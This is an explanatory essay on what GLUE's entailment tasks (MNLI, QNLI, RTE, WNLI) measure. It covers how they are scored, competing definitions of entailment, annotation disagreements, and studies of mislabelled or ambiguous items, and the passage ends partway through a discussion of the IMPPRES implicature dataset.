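# What the GLUE entailment tasks measure: MNLI, QNLI, WNLI and the gap between label and test

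## The GLUE inference tasks and how they are scored

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English-language tasks for testing computer programs that process text. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from datasets that researchers already used, hoping to encourage programs that handle many kinds of language task. In two of the nine tasks, the program judges a single sentence, for instance whether it is grammatical. In three, it compares two texts for similarity of meaning. The remaining four, MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI, are inference tasks and make up four ninths of the overall score.

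In an inference task, a program receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Suppose the premise is "A dog is asleep on the sofa". The hypothesis "There is an animal on the sofa" follows from it, which researchers call entailment. "The sofa is empty" is a contradiction. "The dog is old" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise. The task is called natural language inference, or NLI. Older work calls it "recognising textual entailment", hence the name RTE. These definitions are rough. Researchers disagree about exactly what "follows" means, and the disagreement affects which answers count as right.

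Each dataset has a training part, from which a program learns, a development part, on which its developers check their progress, and a test part. The training and development items come with gold labels, the answers that the benchmark counts as correct, but the test items do not. Developers run their program on the test items and upload its answers to the GLUE website, which marks them against a hidden key and places the program on a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues capped submissions at two a day, since a team with unlimited attempts could slowly fit its program to the key. They report that nobody had ever published the test labels in any form for four of the nine datasets, including MNLI and WNLI, but they make no such claim for QNLI and RTE.

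### Four datasets under one heading

The sizes and examples below come from the copy of GLUE on Hugging Face. In each example, an arrow separates the first text from the second, and the gold label is in brackets.

| Task | Source of the texts | Training items | Test items | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ten sources, including transcribed speech, fiction and government reports | 392,702 | 19,643 | entailment, neutral, contradiction | "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography." → "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." (neutral) |
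| QNLI | Wikipedia, with questions that annotators wrote | 104,743 | 5,463 | entailment, not entailment | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" → "… Digimon Tamers takes a darker and more realistic approach to its story …" (not entailment) |
| RTE | News and Wikipedia | 2,490 | 3,000 | entailment, not entailment | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." → "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." (not entailment) |
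| WNLI | Hand-written pronoun puzzles; fiction books for the test items | 635 | 146 | entailment, not entailment | "I stuck a pin through a carrot … it had a hole." → "The carrot had a hole." (entailment) |

Only MNLI has all three labels. RTE combines data from four yearly competitions, some of which used three labels and some two, and Wang and colleagues made them uniform by merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". In the table's RTE example, a headline reporting that nobody has found weapons contradicts the hypothesis, yet the pair gets the same label as it would if the hypothesis were about the weather. An RTE score therefore doesn't measure whether a program can tell a hypothesis the text contradicts from one it leaves open.

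The GLUE team converted a question-answering test into QNLI and a test of pronoun resolution into WNLI. Both datasets use the idea of inference loosely. A question such as the one about Digimon is neither true nor false, so nothing can entail it in the ordinary sense, and "entailment" in QNLI means that the sentence contains the answer.

In the MNLI example, having two dimensions is different from working because of them, which supports the label neutral, but a reader who takes "dimensions" loosely could reasonably choose entailment.

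MNLI's test items fall into two halves. The 9,796 "matched" items come from the same kinds of text as the training items, and the 9,847 "mismatched" ones from other kinds, so that the second figure gives some idea of how well a program copes with unfamiliar material. (Two small traps await anyone who handles the files. Wang and colleagues give 634 training items for WNLI where Hugging Face has 635, and in the Hugging Face copy the number 1 stands for "entailment" in WNLI but for "not entailment" in QNLI and RTE.)

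GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of about 1,100 hand-built sentence pairs. Each pair has one of the three NLI labels and a tag for the difficulty it illustrates, such as double negation. Systems label these pairs with the classifier they trained on MNLI, and the result does not count toward the overall score. The 2018 system with the best MNLI accuracy, around 77%, scored only 28 on the diagnostic set. That is a low score, though it can't be compared directly with accuracy because it is a correlation, scaled so that uninformed guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 100.

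### From a trained model to one number

Most systems that did well on GLUE start from a pretrained language model, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers first set these parameters by training the model to guess missing words in a very large body of text, which requires no human labelling. The model learns a good deal about how words go together, but this training alone does not teach it to classify sentence pairs.

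In fine-tuning, developers show the model labelled training items from one task, compare its answer with the gold label, adjust the parameters slightly to make the right label more probable, and repeat. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's successor, describes the usual recipe for BERT, a widely used pretrained model. Developers join the two texts into one sequence with a marker between them, feed it to the model, and attach a small classifier that converts the model's internal summary of the pair into a probability for each label. They go through the training items at most ten times, and start each task with a fresh copy of the pretrained model. BERT's reported accuracy on MNLI is therefore the accuracy of a copy trained on about 393,000 MNLI items, all from the same annotation project as the matched test items.

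All four inference tasks use accuracy as their measure, the share of test items on which the program's label matches the gold label. Accuracy is usually compared with the majority-class baseline, which is what a program would score by always giving the most frequent label without reading the items. This baseline is about 33% for MNLI, which has three labels in roughly equal numbers, 50.3% for RTE, and about 50% for QNLI, where the GLUE team balanced the two labels. In the WNLI test set, 95 of the 146 items are labeled "not entailment", so the baseline is 65.1%. An accuracy of 65% is therefore nearly double the baseline on MNLI but no better than the baseline on WNLI.

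None of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 beat 65.1% on WNLI, the score for always guessing the most common label. The team entered that guess for every system. On RTE, the systems scored between 50.1% and 59.2%, at best a little above chance.

The overall GLUE score is an unweighted mean. If a task has several measures, the website averages those first, and then averages the nine task scores s₁ to s₉:

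GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

The strongest system in the 2018 paper scored 33.6, 90.4, 81.2, 73.7, 73.3, 74.3 (MNLI), 79.8 (QNLI), 58.9 (RTE) and 65.1 (WNLI) on the nine tasks, for an average of 70.0. Just over 7 of those 70 points come from the WNLI guess. The average also mixes units, because 33.6 and 73.3 are correlation coefficients multiplied by 100 and the rest are accuracies or related measures.

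GLUE weights every task equally, so the 146 WNLI items count as much as the 19,643 MNLI items. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the GLUE score by 0.076 points, about 135 times as much as one more on MNLI. Wang and colleagues kept equal weighting for SuperGLUE, explaining that they had no fair criterion for choosing other weights. By mid-2019 the best accuracy on WNLI had risen from 65.1% to 90.4%, a gain of 37 correct answers that adds 2.8 points to a GLUE score. By comparison, the leading system in July 2019 scored 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human estimate.

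GLUE stopped being useful for comparing leading models years ago. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mainly use it to rank encoders, which are comparatively small models that sort or index text instead of writing it. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a GLUE score of 91.0 for a model with 380 million parameters, and *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 for one with 31 million. Some researchers use a few GLUE tasks to check that a model keeps its general abilities after they edit what it has learned, as in *HiEdit* (2026). Others copy GLUE's design for another language, as *ltzGLUE* (2026) does for Luxembourgish.

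The newer scores are calculated differently from the leaderboard scores. Park and colleagues leave out WNLI, average the other eight tasks, and report results on the public development items, which they also use to pick the best version of each model. Their 91.0 is therefore not comparable to the 88.4 from 2019, although both scores go by the same name.

### What the number is evidence for

An accuracy of 90% on MNLI means that a program gave the expected label to 90% of the sentence pairs it was tested on. People usually want to know how well the program draws inferences, which nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call a hidden quantity like this a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the word to the capabilities of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity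 as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. A mathematics exam made of long English word problems has poor construct validity for pupils who read little English, because their marks partly reflect their reading.

In Cronbach and Meehl's original 1955 formulation of construct validity, tests of the same construct should agree with one another more than they agree with tests of something else. If MNLI and RTE both measure the ability to recognise entailment, a program that improves on one should tend to improve on the other. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) sets a stricter standard, under which any clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to every other reasonable test of the same task in the same domain.

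GLUE's name implies a much larger claim, that the benchmark measures general language understanding, and critics have disputed it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that no finite set of examples can represent "language understanding" in general, because any such set is specific to its data and context. Models later passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE as well. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) gives two possible explanations: either machines now have general language understanding, or the tests missed much of what it involves. It reports a consensus for the second. This criticism seems right about the average over nine tasks, but it applies less to the narrower claim that MNLI measures how well a program recognises entailment. That claim could still be true, and testing it requires looking at how people made the dataset.

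In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) distinguishes two ways to specify a task. An intensional description states the task in words, such as "decide whether the second sentence follows from the first". An extensional description gives a set of examples, each an input with its correct output. MNLI is specified both as the task of recognising entailment and as a set of 392,702 labelled training pairs plus the test items.

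To turn a task description into labelled examples, someone has to write an instruction for annotators. In Schlangen's sample instruction for entailment, annotators decide whether a situation that sentence A describes well "could normally also be described by sentence B". The word "normally" is not in the task description. It allows annotators to use background knowledge about how things usually go, which a logician would not accept. An annotator who follows the instruction perfectly may therefore produce labels that do not fit the description, at least as some people understand it.

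People understand NLI differently. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology to rate, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines each of eight tasks. The ratings for NLI ranged from 2 to 6, and NLI and sentiment analysis came out as the two less clearly defined tasks. The sample is small and mostly academic, but it consists of people who build and use such tests. Vague targets are also common in newer benchmarks. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested.

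Schlangen distinguishes between verifying and validating a dataset. Verifying it means checking whether each label is correct according to the task description. Validating it means checking whether the examples together represent the task. A thousand accurate captions of giraffe photographs would pass the first check but fail the second if the task were describing images in general. As a practical test, he suggests withholding information that the task seems to require and seeing whether a model still succeeds. If it does, the dataset represents the task poorly. For entailment, the obvious information to withhold is the premise.

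The difference between a task's description and its examples matters more when a model is fine-tuned. A person taking an intelligence test uses abilities acquired elsewhere, whereas a fine-tuned model has learned the task from the dataset that supplies the test. Schlangen compares this to a school that prepares its pupils specifically for the exam. A high score directly shows that a learning method can pick up whatever regularities link the texts to the labels in that dataset. Concluding that the model can do the task as described requires separate reasons to think the dataset represents that task. One such reason would be that a model trained only on the original examples also succeeds on new examples of the same task, collected under a different instruction.

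## Competing definitions of entailment, from logic to crowd judgement

Schlangen's sample instruction depended on the word "normally", and researchers have argued over such words for as long as they have built inference datasets. Logic, the RTE competitions and MNLI each define entailment differently. The same pair of sentences can be an entailment under one definition and neutral under another, so a program can lose points for an answer that a logician would call correct.

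### Truth in every possible world

In logic and formal linguistics, a premise P entails a hypothesis H if H is true in every possible world in which P is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. To show that P doesn't entail H, it is enough to describe one situation, however far-fetched, in which P is true and H is false. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "There is an animal on the sofa" because no situation could include a dog that wasn't an animal.

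In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish the possible-worlds definition of entailment from a stricter one, formal entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", because the inference holds whatever adjectives replace "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. The possible-worlds definition covers both cases because it keeps the meanings of words fixed while the facts vary.

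It still excludes inferences that almost any reader would accept. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) points out that "There are Algerians in Paris" does not entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could come to belong to another country.

The definition also admits pairs that no reader would accept. A self-contradictory premise is true in no possible world, so there is no world in which it is true and the hypothesis is false. It therefore entails every hypothesis, including "El Paso is the capital of Texas". Similarly, a set of mathematical axioms entails every theorem that follows from it, even theorems nobody has proved. Korman and colleagues imagine someone who asks a search engine about a theorem on prime numbers and gets back a page listing the axioms of set theory, which entail the answer but are useless to the person who asked.

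People who build language-processing programs have "rarely if ever" tested them directly against this definition, according to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. One obstacle they mention is that the definition assumes words and constructions have the same meaning in every context, which is a strong assumption for ordinary text.

### What a typical reader would infer

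Ido Dagan and colleagues, who organised the first RTE challenge in 2005, adopted a looser definition. A text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may rely on common background knowledge and a common understanding of the language. This lowers the standard from certainty to high likelihood and makes entailment depend on what people typically infer. Dagan and colleagues described the definition as "clearly not mature yet" and expected it to change as problems came to light.

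*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the guidelines that annotators received. They first require that the text fully entail the hypothesis, but then accept inferences that are "very probable (but not completely certain)". One text in the first RTE challenge describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and the hypothesis is that Yemen's national language is Arabic. The gold label is entailment, although a state could be all three and have no national language.

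Background knowledge can make a hypothesis seem true regardless of the text. Someone who already knows that Arabic is the national language of Yemen would judge a hypothesis saying so most likely true after reading any text, even an unrelated one. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* sets out a condition that the organisers of a later round added to address this. The text and the reader's knowledge together must entail the hypothesis, but the knowledge alone must not.

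Korman and colleagues found further counterexamples. Suppose a text reads "John entered a million-ticket raffle" and the hypothesis is "John lost the raffle". Readers would infer that John most likely lost, so the rule makes this an entailment, even though the text leaves the winner open. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket holder, so the text would entail of each one that they lost, although somebody must have won. Replacing "most likely" with "extremely likely" wouldn't help, because a large enough raffle makes each loss likely enough to meet any threshold short of certainty.

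The rule can also miss entailments. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" surely entails that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would infer this because it wouldn't occur to them.

Korman and colleagues therefore propose that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring it, whether or not the reader does so. They also drop the reference to likelihood, because a reader of the raffle text is justified in concluding that John probably lost but not that he lost. Finally, they make entailment relative to a group of readers. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, but not for people who have never heard of Tauranga.

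This proposal handles the puzzle cases well. It is less useful for writing instructions, because annotators presumably think all their inferences are justified.

### MNLI's two wordings

To collect MNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) showed each annotator a line from a source text and asked for three new sentences, one for each label. The annotators were to use only the line and "what you know about the world". For entailment, they wrote a sentence that is "definitely correct about the situation or event in the line", for neutral, one that "might be correct", and for contradiction, one that is "definitely incorrect". This wording comes from the prompt for non-fiction sources. Four other versions adapted it to speech, fiction, letters and the report on the September 11 attacks.

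Williams and colleagues use different words to explain the labels to readers of the paper. An entailed hypothesis is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true", a contradictory one is necessarily false or inappropriate, and a neutral one is neither.

"Whenever" covers every situation in which the premise is true, so this wording is close to the possible-worlds definition. The prompt is about only the situation described in the line, so an annotator who follows it imagines a particular scene and writes something they are sure of. People can be certain that Algerians in Paris are in France without having any view on whether Paris is necessarily French.

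The word "appropriate" has the opposite effect. Williams and colleagues do not define it, but they probably needed it because of their source texts. MNLI includes telephone conversations, and an automatic parser recognised only 71% of the telephone premises as complete sentences, compared with 97% of those from travel guides. A question, a request or a half-finished remark is neither true nor false, so no hypothesis can be true "whenever" such a premise is true. With "appropriate" in the definition, annotators can still pair "Could you close the window?" with "The speaker wants the window closed".

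The drawback is that a sentence can be appropriate to conclude without being guaranteed to be true. If a newspaper reports that most of the passengers in a crash survived, it is appropriate to conclude that some died, yet "most survived" would still be true if everybody had. The main text of the non-fiction prompt did not include the word "appropriate", so the word is better evidence of what the researchers would accept than of what the annotators had in mind.

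The phrase "what you know about the world" allows more background knowledge than the RTE rule does. Dagan and colleagues limited readers to common knowledge, whereas an MNLI annotator from Tauranga could properly write that Phil Rudd is from New Zealand. The MNLI prompt also lacks the later RTE organisers' rule against hypotheses that the annotator's knowledge would establish on its own, though it excludes some of these by requiring the sentence to be about the situation in the line.

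In one respect, though, MNLI is stricter than RTE. A sentence that is nearly certain to be true, or nearly certain to be false, still only "might be correct", so it belongs under neutral. "John lost the raffle" and "John won the raffle" would both be neutral in MNLI, while under the RTE rule the text entails that he lost.

### Four pairs under each definition

Some pairs are entailments on any reading. One MNLI premise is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", and its hypothesis replaces "received" with "got" and leaves out the time. All four people who checked the pair chose entailment. The pairs below are harder. The first comes from MNLI. Korman and colleagues made up the other three, which MNLI's annotators never saw, so the last two columns show what the wording implies for them.

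| Premise → hypothesis | True in every possible world? | Most likely true, to a typical reader? | "Definitely correct"? | "Necessarily true or appropriate"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a lacto-vegetarian." → "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." | no | doubtful | no | only if "appropriate" is enough |
| "There are Algerians in Paris" → "There are Algerians in France" | no | yes | yes | yes, if the usual facts hold |
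| "John entered a million-ticket raffle" → "John lost the raffle" | no | yes | no | no |
| "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" → "Some of the passengers died in the crash" | no | yes | doubtful | yes, as "appropriate" |

A lacto-vegetarian eats dairy products but no meat. Someone could live this way for religious reasons, drink milk every day and dislike cheese, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis in the logical sense. Under the RTE rule, a reader would infer that the speaker eats dairy, but most readers would probably not infer a love of cheese, which is a guess about the speaker's motives.

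Of the four people who checked this pair, three chose neutral and one chose entailment. MNLI's gold label is the one chosen by at least three of five people, the four checkers and the hypothesis's author, so here it is neutral. Nobody recorded why one checker chose entailment. It may have been a slip, or the checker may have thought that this is what a lacto-vegetarian would say, which is roughly what "appropriate" means.

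Other MNLI items suggest that annotators applied "definitely correct" unevenly. One premise describes children who tend gardens and gain a new appreciation of the land, their heritage and their community. The hypothesis, "All of the children love working in their gardens", is a natural guess, yet all four checkers labelled it neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote a training item with the premise "Historical heritage is very much the theme at Ichidani". Its hypothesis, that Ichidani's historical heritage is important, is labelled as entailment. But a tourist site can have a heritage theme even if that heritage matters to nobody else. Only the annotator who wrote this hypothesis labelled it, because Williams and colleagues had other people check just the development and test items.

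### Whether ordinary readers should decide

The linguists Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch criticised the RTE rule from the start, arguing in 2005 that the organisers should define the task more precisely, limit how much world knowledge could count, and keep different types of inference apart. They wanted to separate entailments from implicatures, which are things a speaker conveys without strictly stating them. Some come with particular words, such as "but", which suggests a contrast. Others depend on what people expect of each other in conversation. For example, readers take "most survived" to mean "not all survived" because a reporter who knew that everyone had survived would have said so.

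Their best argument is that a wrong answer may not show a failure to understand language. Suppose the gold label is entailment for the crash report and the claim that some passengers died. A program that answers "not entailment" loses a point for giving the logician's answer, and the score doesn't show whether it misunderstood "most" or only failed to draw an implicature. A program that gets the Yemen pair wrong may have understood the text perfectly but lacked a fact about Yemen. Zaenen and colleagues held that a program "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world", though it could not be said to understand language unless it could handle textual inferences.

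Christopher Manning, a computational linguist, replied in 2006 that the standard should be what a person would be happy to infer from a text. In a passage that Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote, he asks for judges who are "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", and not for "semanticists or similar academics". The judges should use whatever knowledge they normally bring to reading.

The strongest argument for this view is that it fits what people want from such programs. Someone searching for evidence that mobile phones affect male fertility would want to find an article reporting that phones lower sperm counts. The match depends partly on word meaning and partly on biology, and the person searching doesn't care how much it depends on each. Manning's standard is also practical because untrained people can apply it. It is hard to see how anyone could have collected MNLI's 433,000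 pairs if each annotator had to tell apart several kinds of implicature.

Both sides preferred to call the task "inference" rather than "entailment", because it no longer matched what linguists meant by entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a choice between a precise but possibly impractical definition and an organic but possibly ill-defined one. They report that the field never formally settled the matter but has clearly moved toward Manning's side, and they cite MNLI among their examples.

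Manning's view seems right for a search engine but not for a benchmark that is supposed to reveal what programs understand, because a single accuracy figure over mixed types of inference can't show which types a program has mastered. The tagged pairs in GLUE's diagnostic set partly provide what Zaenen and colleagues wanted.

### How many RTE entailments survive a strict reading

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *Improving the precision of natural textual entailment problem datasets*, tested how much the looser rule matters. They randomly drew 150 items labelled "yes", meaning entailment, from the development set of RTE-3, the 2007 challenge and one of the four whose data GLUE combines. Three experts in logic or linguistics rejudged each item, looking for missing premises, which are assumptions that an inference needs but the text does not state. The experts could answer "yes" and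 list what they had assumed, or "no" and explain why. The two researchers judged 30 items each themselves, and the work took nearly six months.

One expert skipped an item, leaving 449 judgements. The experts accepted the entailment as it stood in 223, accepted it only with an added premise in 146, and rejected it in 80. They therefore had some doubt about the official label in about half of the judgements.

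Experts who noticed the same missing assumption could still disagree on whether the answer was "yes, if" or "no, because". In one item, the text describes Philip Morris as the company that makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis is that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. All three experts noticed that making a product doesn't imply owning the brand. Two assumed ownership and answered "yes", while the third answered "no".

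Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.21 for yes against no and 0.33 for doubtful against certain. They consider this a sign of good reliability, which seems generous for values this low.

The two researchers then made the final decision on each item, sometimes siding with a single expert who had spotted a problem that the others missed. They rejected 42 of the 150 entailments, accepted 64 only with added premises, and accepted the remaining 44, fewer than one in three, as written. These figures are stricter than the experts' own judgements and rest on the opinion of two people.

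Most of the 42 rejected items fall into a few groups. In 12 items, the original annotators had treated a claim as a fact. For example, one text reports the British Medical Association's warning that mental health problems among children are on the rise, and the hypothesis states that they are increasing. In eight items, the annotators had confused an intention with an event, as when a football club allows a player to leave in 1987 and the hypothesis is that he left. In six, they had treated something past as still true, as when a Dutch coalition government has collapsed and the hypothesis describes it in the present tense.

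These should not all be counted as annotation errors, because under the RTE rule a reader who trusts the British Medical Association is right to answer "yes". The study shows that the two definitions give very different results when people apply them to the same news text. It covers only items labelled "yes", though, and Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis did not repeat it for MNLI. They suspect that annotators relax their standards to give "yes" and "no" about equally often. MNLI's writers had less reason to do so, since they made up their own hypotheses and could always choose one that clearly fit the label.

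The study also lends some support to Manning. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis wanted precision as much as Zaenen and colleagues did, but they found it hard to separate knowledge of words from knowledge of the world. For example, the entailment from murdering someone to killing them looks like a fact about English, but a person with little legal background might not know exactly what counts as murder. The two researchers also noticed that people judging such pairs use only some of what they know, guessing at what the test expects. They therefore let the experts use any knowledge they liked, provided they wrote it down.

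### Entailment by democracy

Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the term "entailment by democracy" for the prevailing practice, in which a consequence is whatever typical annotators perceive as one. They consider it a reasonable way to study how people use language, but not a basis for calling an inference correct. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors of reasoning, which experts also make, and a program could score well by reproducing them. The 12 RTE items that treat a claim as a fact are examples. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis classify them as appeals to authority, a textbook fallacy. A program that did not treat the British Medical Association's claim as fact would have lost a point.

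In MNLI, each training item has one label, from the person who wrote the hypothesis, and each test item has labels from five people. To guide the checkers, the researchers gave them instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, labelled 1% of the items themselves, and paid a dollar each time a checker's label matched theirs. On the lacto-vegetarian pair, the majority chose the label that strict logic gives. On a pair like the one about the crash, five people could easily choose entailment, and a program that reasoned strictly would then get the item wrong.

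## Points the MNLI instructions leave undecided

An annotator who takes "definitely correct" at face value must still decide several things that the MNLI prompt doesn't settle: whether both sentences describe the same event, whether anything can follow from a question, whether a speaker's hint counts as part of what they said, and what belongs under neutral apart from whatever is left over. Two sensible people can decide these differently and so give the same pair different labels.

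### Whether both sentences describe the same event

One MNLI pair has the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way," from a recorded conversation, and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." A reader who takes "later" to mean later than the occasion in the premise will choose contradiction, but one who can't tell what "later" refers to could reasonably choose neutral. Of the four people who checked this pair, three chose contradiction and one chose neutral.

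The standard example of the problem comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, the dataset of caption-based sentence pairs that MNLI was modeled on. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" rules out "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Otherwise both can be true, and the pair is neutral.

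Reference determinacy is the assumption that a premise and hypothesis refer to the same people, things and events. Without it, few everyday sentences would contradict each other, because they could be about different things. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) describes a dataset whose annotators had to judge from the surrounding documents whether two texts shared a subject. The dataset contains few contradictions, probably in part because a shared subject is hard to establish.

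MNLI's writers had to compose sentences "about the situation or event in the line", which only partly settles what a hypothesis refers to. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, point out that it is not always clear which person or event to compare, and that the guidelines give no rule about time. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is true if it refers to the time after a release was published.

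Reference determinacy causes more trouble when people apply a trained model to texts that nobody wrote as a pair. In automated fact-checking, for example, the hypothesis is a claim and the premise is a sentence that a search engine found, so the two may be about different things. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefNLI, a benchmark that measures how models handle such pairs.

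The researchers took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim with a keyword search. A widely used NLI model then labelled every sentence in those passages against the claim. It labelled sentences as contradictions on many pages about the wrong subject. The researchers drew a random sample of the sentences that the model had labelled as entailment or contradiction but that did not come from the correct page, and labelled 1,143 pairs themselves.

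They judged 905 of these pairs neutral, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. One of the neutral pairs combines a sentence about a company looking for rare-earth elements with the claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal. The model had labelled this pair a contradiction, although the sentence has no bearing on coal, wherever the company was looking. The remaining 135 pairs were ambiguous, for instance because the label depended on who "he" was.

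Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned another language model, T5, on various NLI datasets and tested each version. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model from 2023, after showing it eight worked examples. The results below cover the 1,008 unambiguous pairs.

| Model | Its "contradiction" answers that were right | Its "entailment" answers that were right | Neutral pairs it recognised |
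|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on SNLI | 8% | 51% | 22% |
| T5 trained on MNLI | 11% | 63% | 42% |
| T5 trained on Adversarial NLI, a later dataset | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| T5 trained on five datasets together | 16% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 37% | 57% | 90% |

The version trained on MNLI answered "contradiction" for about 570 of the 1,008 pairs and was right about 62 of them. Gemini made far fewer of these mistakes, though nearly two thirds of its "contradiction" answers were wrong.

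These error rates are higher than a fact-checker would see in practice, because RefNLI contains only pairs that a similar model had already labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", mostly wrongly. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute numbers. There is some direct evidence that the training data causes the errors. The researchers removed training entailments and contradictions whose two sentences had few words in common, which probably depend most on reference determinacy. The version trained on all five datasets then recognised 69% of the neutral pairs, up from 54%, but its "contradiction" answers were still wrong four times out of five.

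MNLI's writers worked from the premise and wrote about the same situation, so the dataset contains few pairs in which the second sentence is about something else. A model trained on MNLI can score well on it without learning to recognize such pairs.

### Questions, commands and fragments

The premises in MNLI come from real texts, and many of them are not statements. Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023), in *When Truth Matters*, quote three pairs from the training data:

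- "Did Loral harm national security?" → "National security was not in danger." (contradiction)
- "Happy Hanukkah, everybody!" → "Everyone, have a happy Hanukkah!" (entailment)
- "The kids." → "The adults." (contradiction)

They argue that all three should be neutral, because a question, a wish or a bare noun phrase is neither true nor false and so can't make a hypothesis true. Their test is whether someone could reply "This is not true". Nobody could sensibly say that to a person who has just wished them a happy Hanukkah. Someone who asks about Loral assumes, for example, that national security could have been at risk, but doesn't claim it.

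In a random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs, the researchers counted 153 premises that were questions, commands or incomprehensible fragments. Since about two thirds of MNLI pairs have the label entailment or contradiction, they estimate that around 10% of the dataset is mislabelled.

Gubelmann and colleagues next collected 406 such premises, checked by hand, and the hypotheses that MNLI's annotators had written for them, for a total of 1,218 pairs. They think all of these pairs should be neutral. They tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI, after training them a little further on ordinary MNLI pairs. On average, the models labeled 32% of the 1,218 pairs neutral. Gubelmann and colleagues describe this as almost exactly random and conclude that the models are insensitive to sentence type.

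The conclusion is right, but "random" is misleading. Each premise came with one hypothesis per label, so a model that reproduced MNLI's labels perfectly would answer "neutral" for a third of these pairs. The pairs also came from MNLI's training set, so the models had already trained on them with the original labels and had most likely learned to label them as MNLI does.

The researchers changed this by training the models on 6,000 more examples, in which every neutral pair had a premise that an automatic parser had classified as a question, command or fragment. The best model then answered "neutral" for 89% of the test pairs, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items fell from 87% to 77%. The researchers attribute most of this loss to test items that are mislabelled by their standard. Part of it may also have come from the extra training, which contained hardly any neutral pairs with a normal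 statement as the premise.

MNLI's labels can be reasonably defended, too. The linguists Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed in 1984 that one question entails another if every answer to the first also answers the second. "Who came to the party?" would then entail "Did Mary come to the party?", provided that answers must be complete. Jiang and de Marneffe bring up this definition because 81.8% of the questions used as hypotheses in MNLI's development sets also have a question as their premise. Gubelmann and colleagues accept that this notion is useful for retrieving information, but they don't think MNLI's instructions describe it.

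This depends on how broadly we read the word "appropriate" in Williams and colleagues' definition. Wishing everyone a happy Hanukkah in slightly different words is surely appropriate whenever the first wish is, so the second pair can keep its label. The contradiction between "The kids" and "The adults" is harder to defend under any definition. The 10% estimate is therefore an upper limit, which applies only if truth is the sole criterion.

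### What a speaker implies

Suppose the premise is "Jo ate some of the cake" and the hypothesis is "Jo didn't eat all of the cake". In logic, "some" means at least one and possibly all, so the pair is neutral. In conversation, most listeners would conclude that some cake was left, so for them the pair is an entailment. That conclusion is an implicature, and the speaker can take it back without contradiction by adding "In fact, Jo ate all of it."

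The choice also affects pairs that look trivial. "Jo ate all of the cake" entails "Jo ate some of the cake" in logic, but contradicts it if "some" means "some but not all".

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tests which of the two readings a model learns from MNLI. Its dataset, IMPPRES, contains over 25,000 sentence pairs that a program generated from templates written by linguists. The part on implicatures covers six kinds of word scale, including some/all, or/and, and good/excellent, with 100 sets of twelve pairs for each kind. In each set, six pairs have both a logical answer key and a pragmatic one, which counts what a speaker would normally convey. The other six are controls, such as "all" against "none", on which both keys agree.

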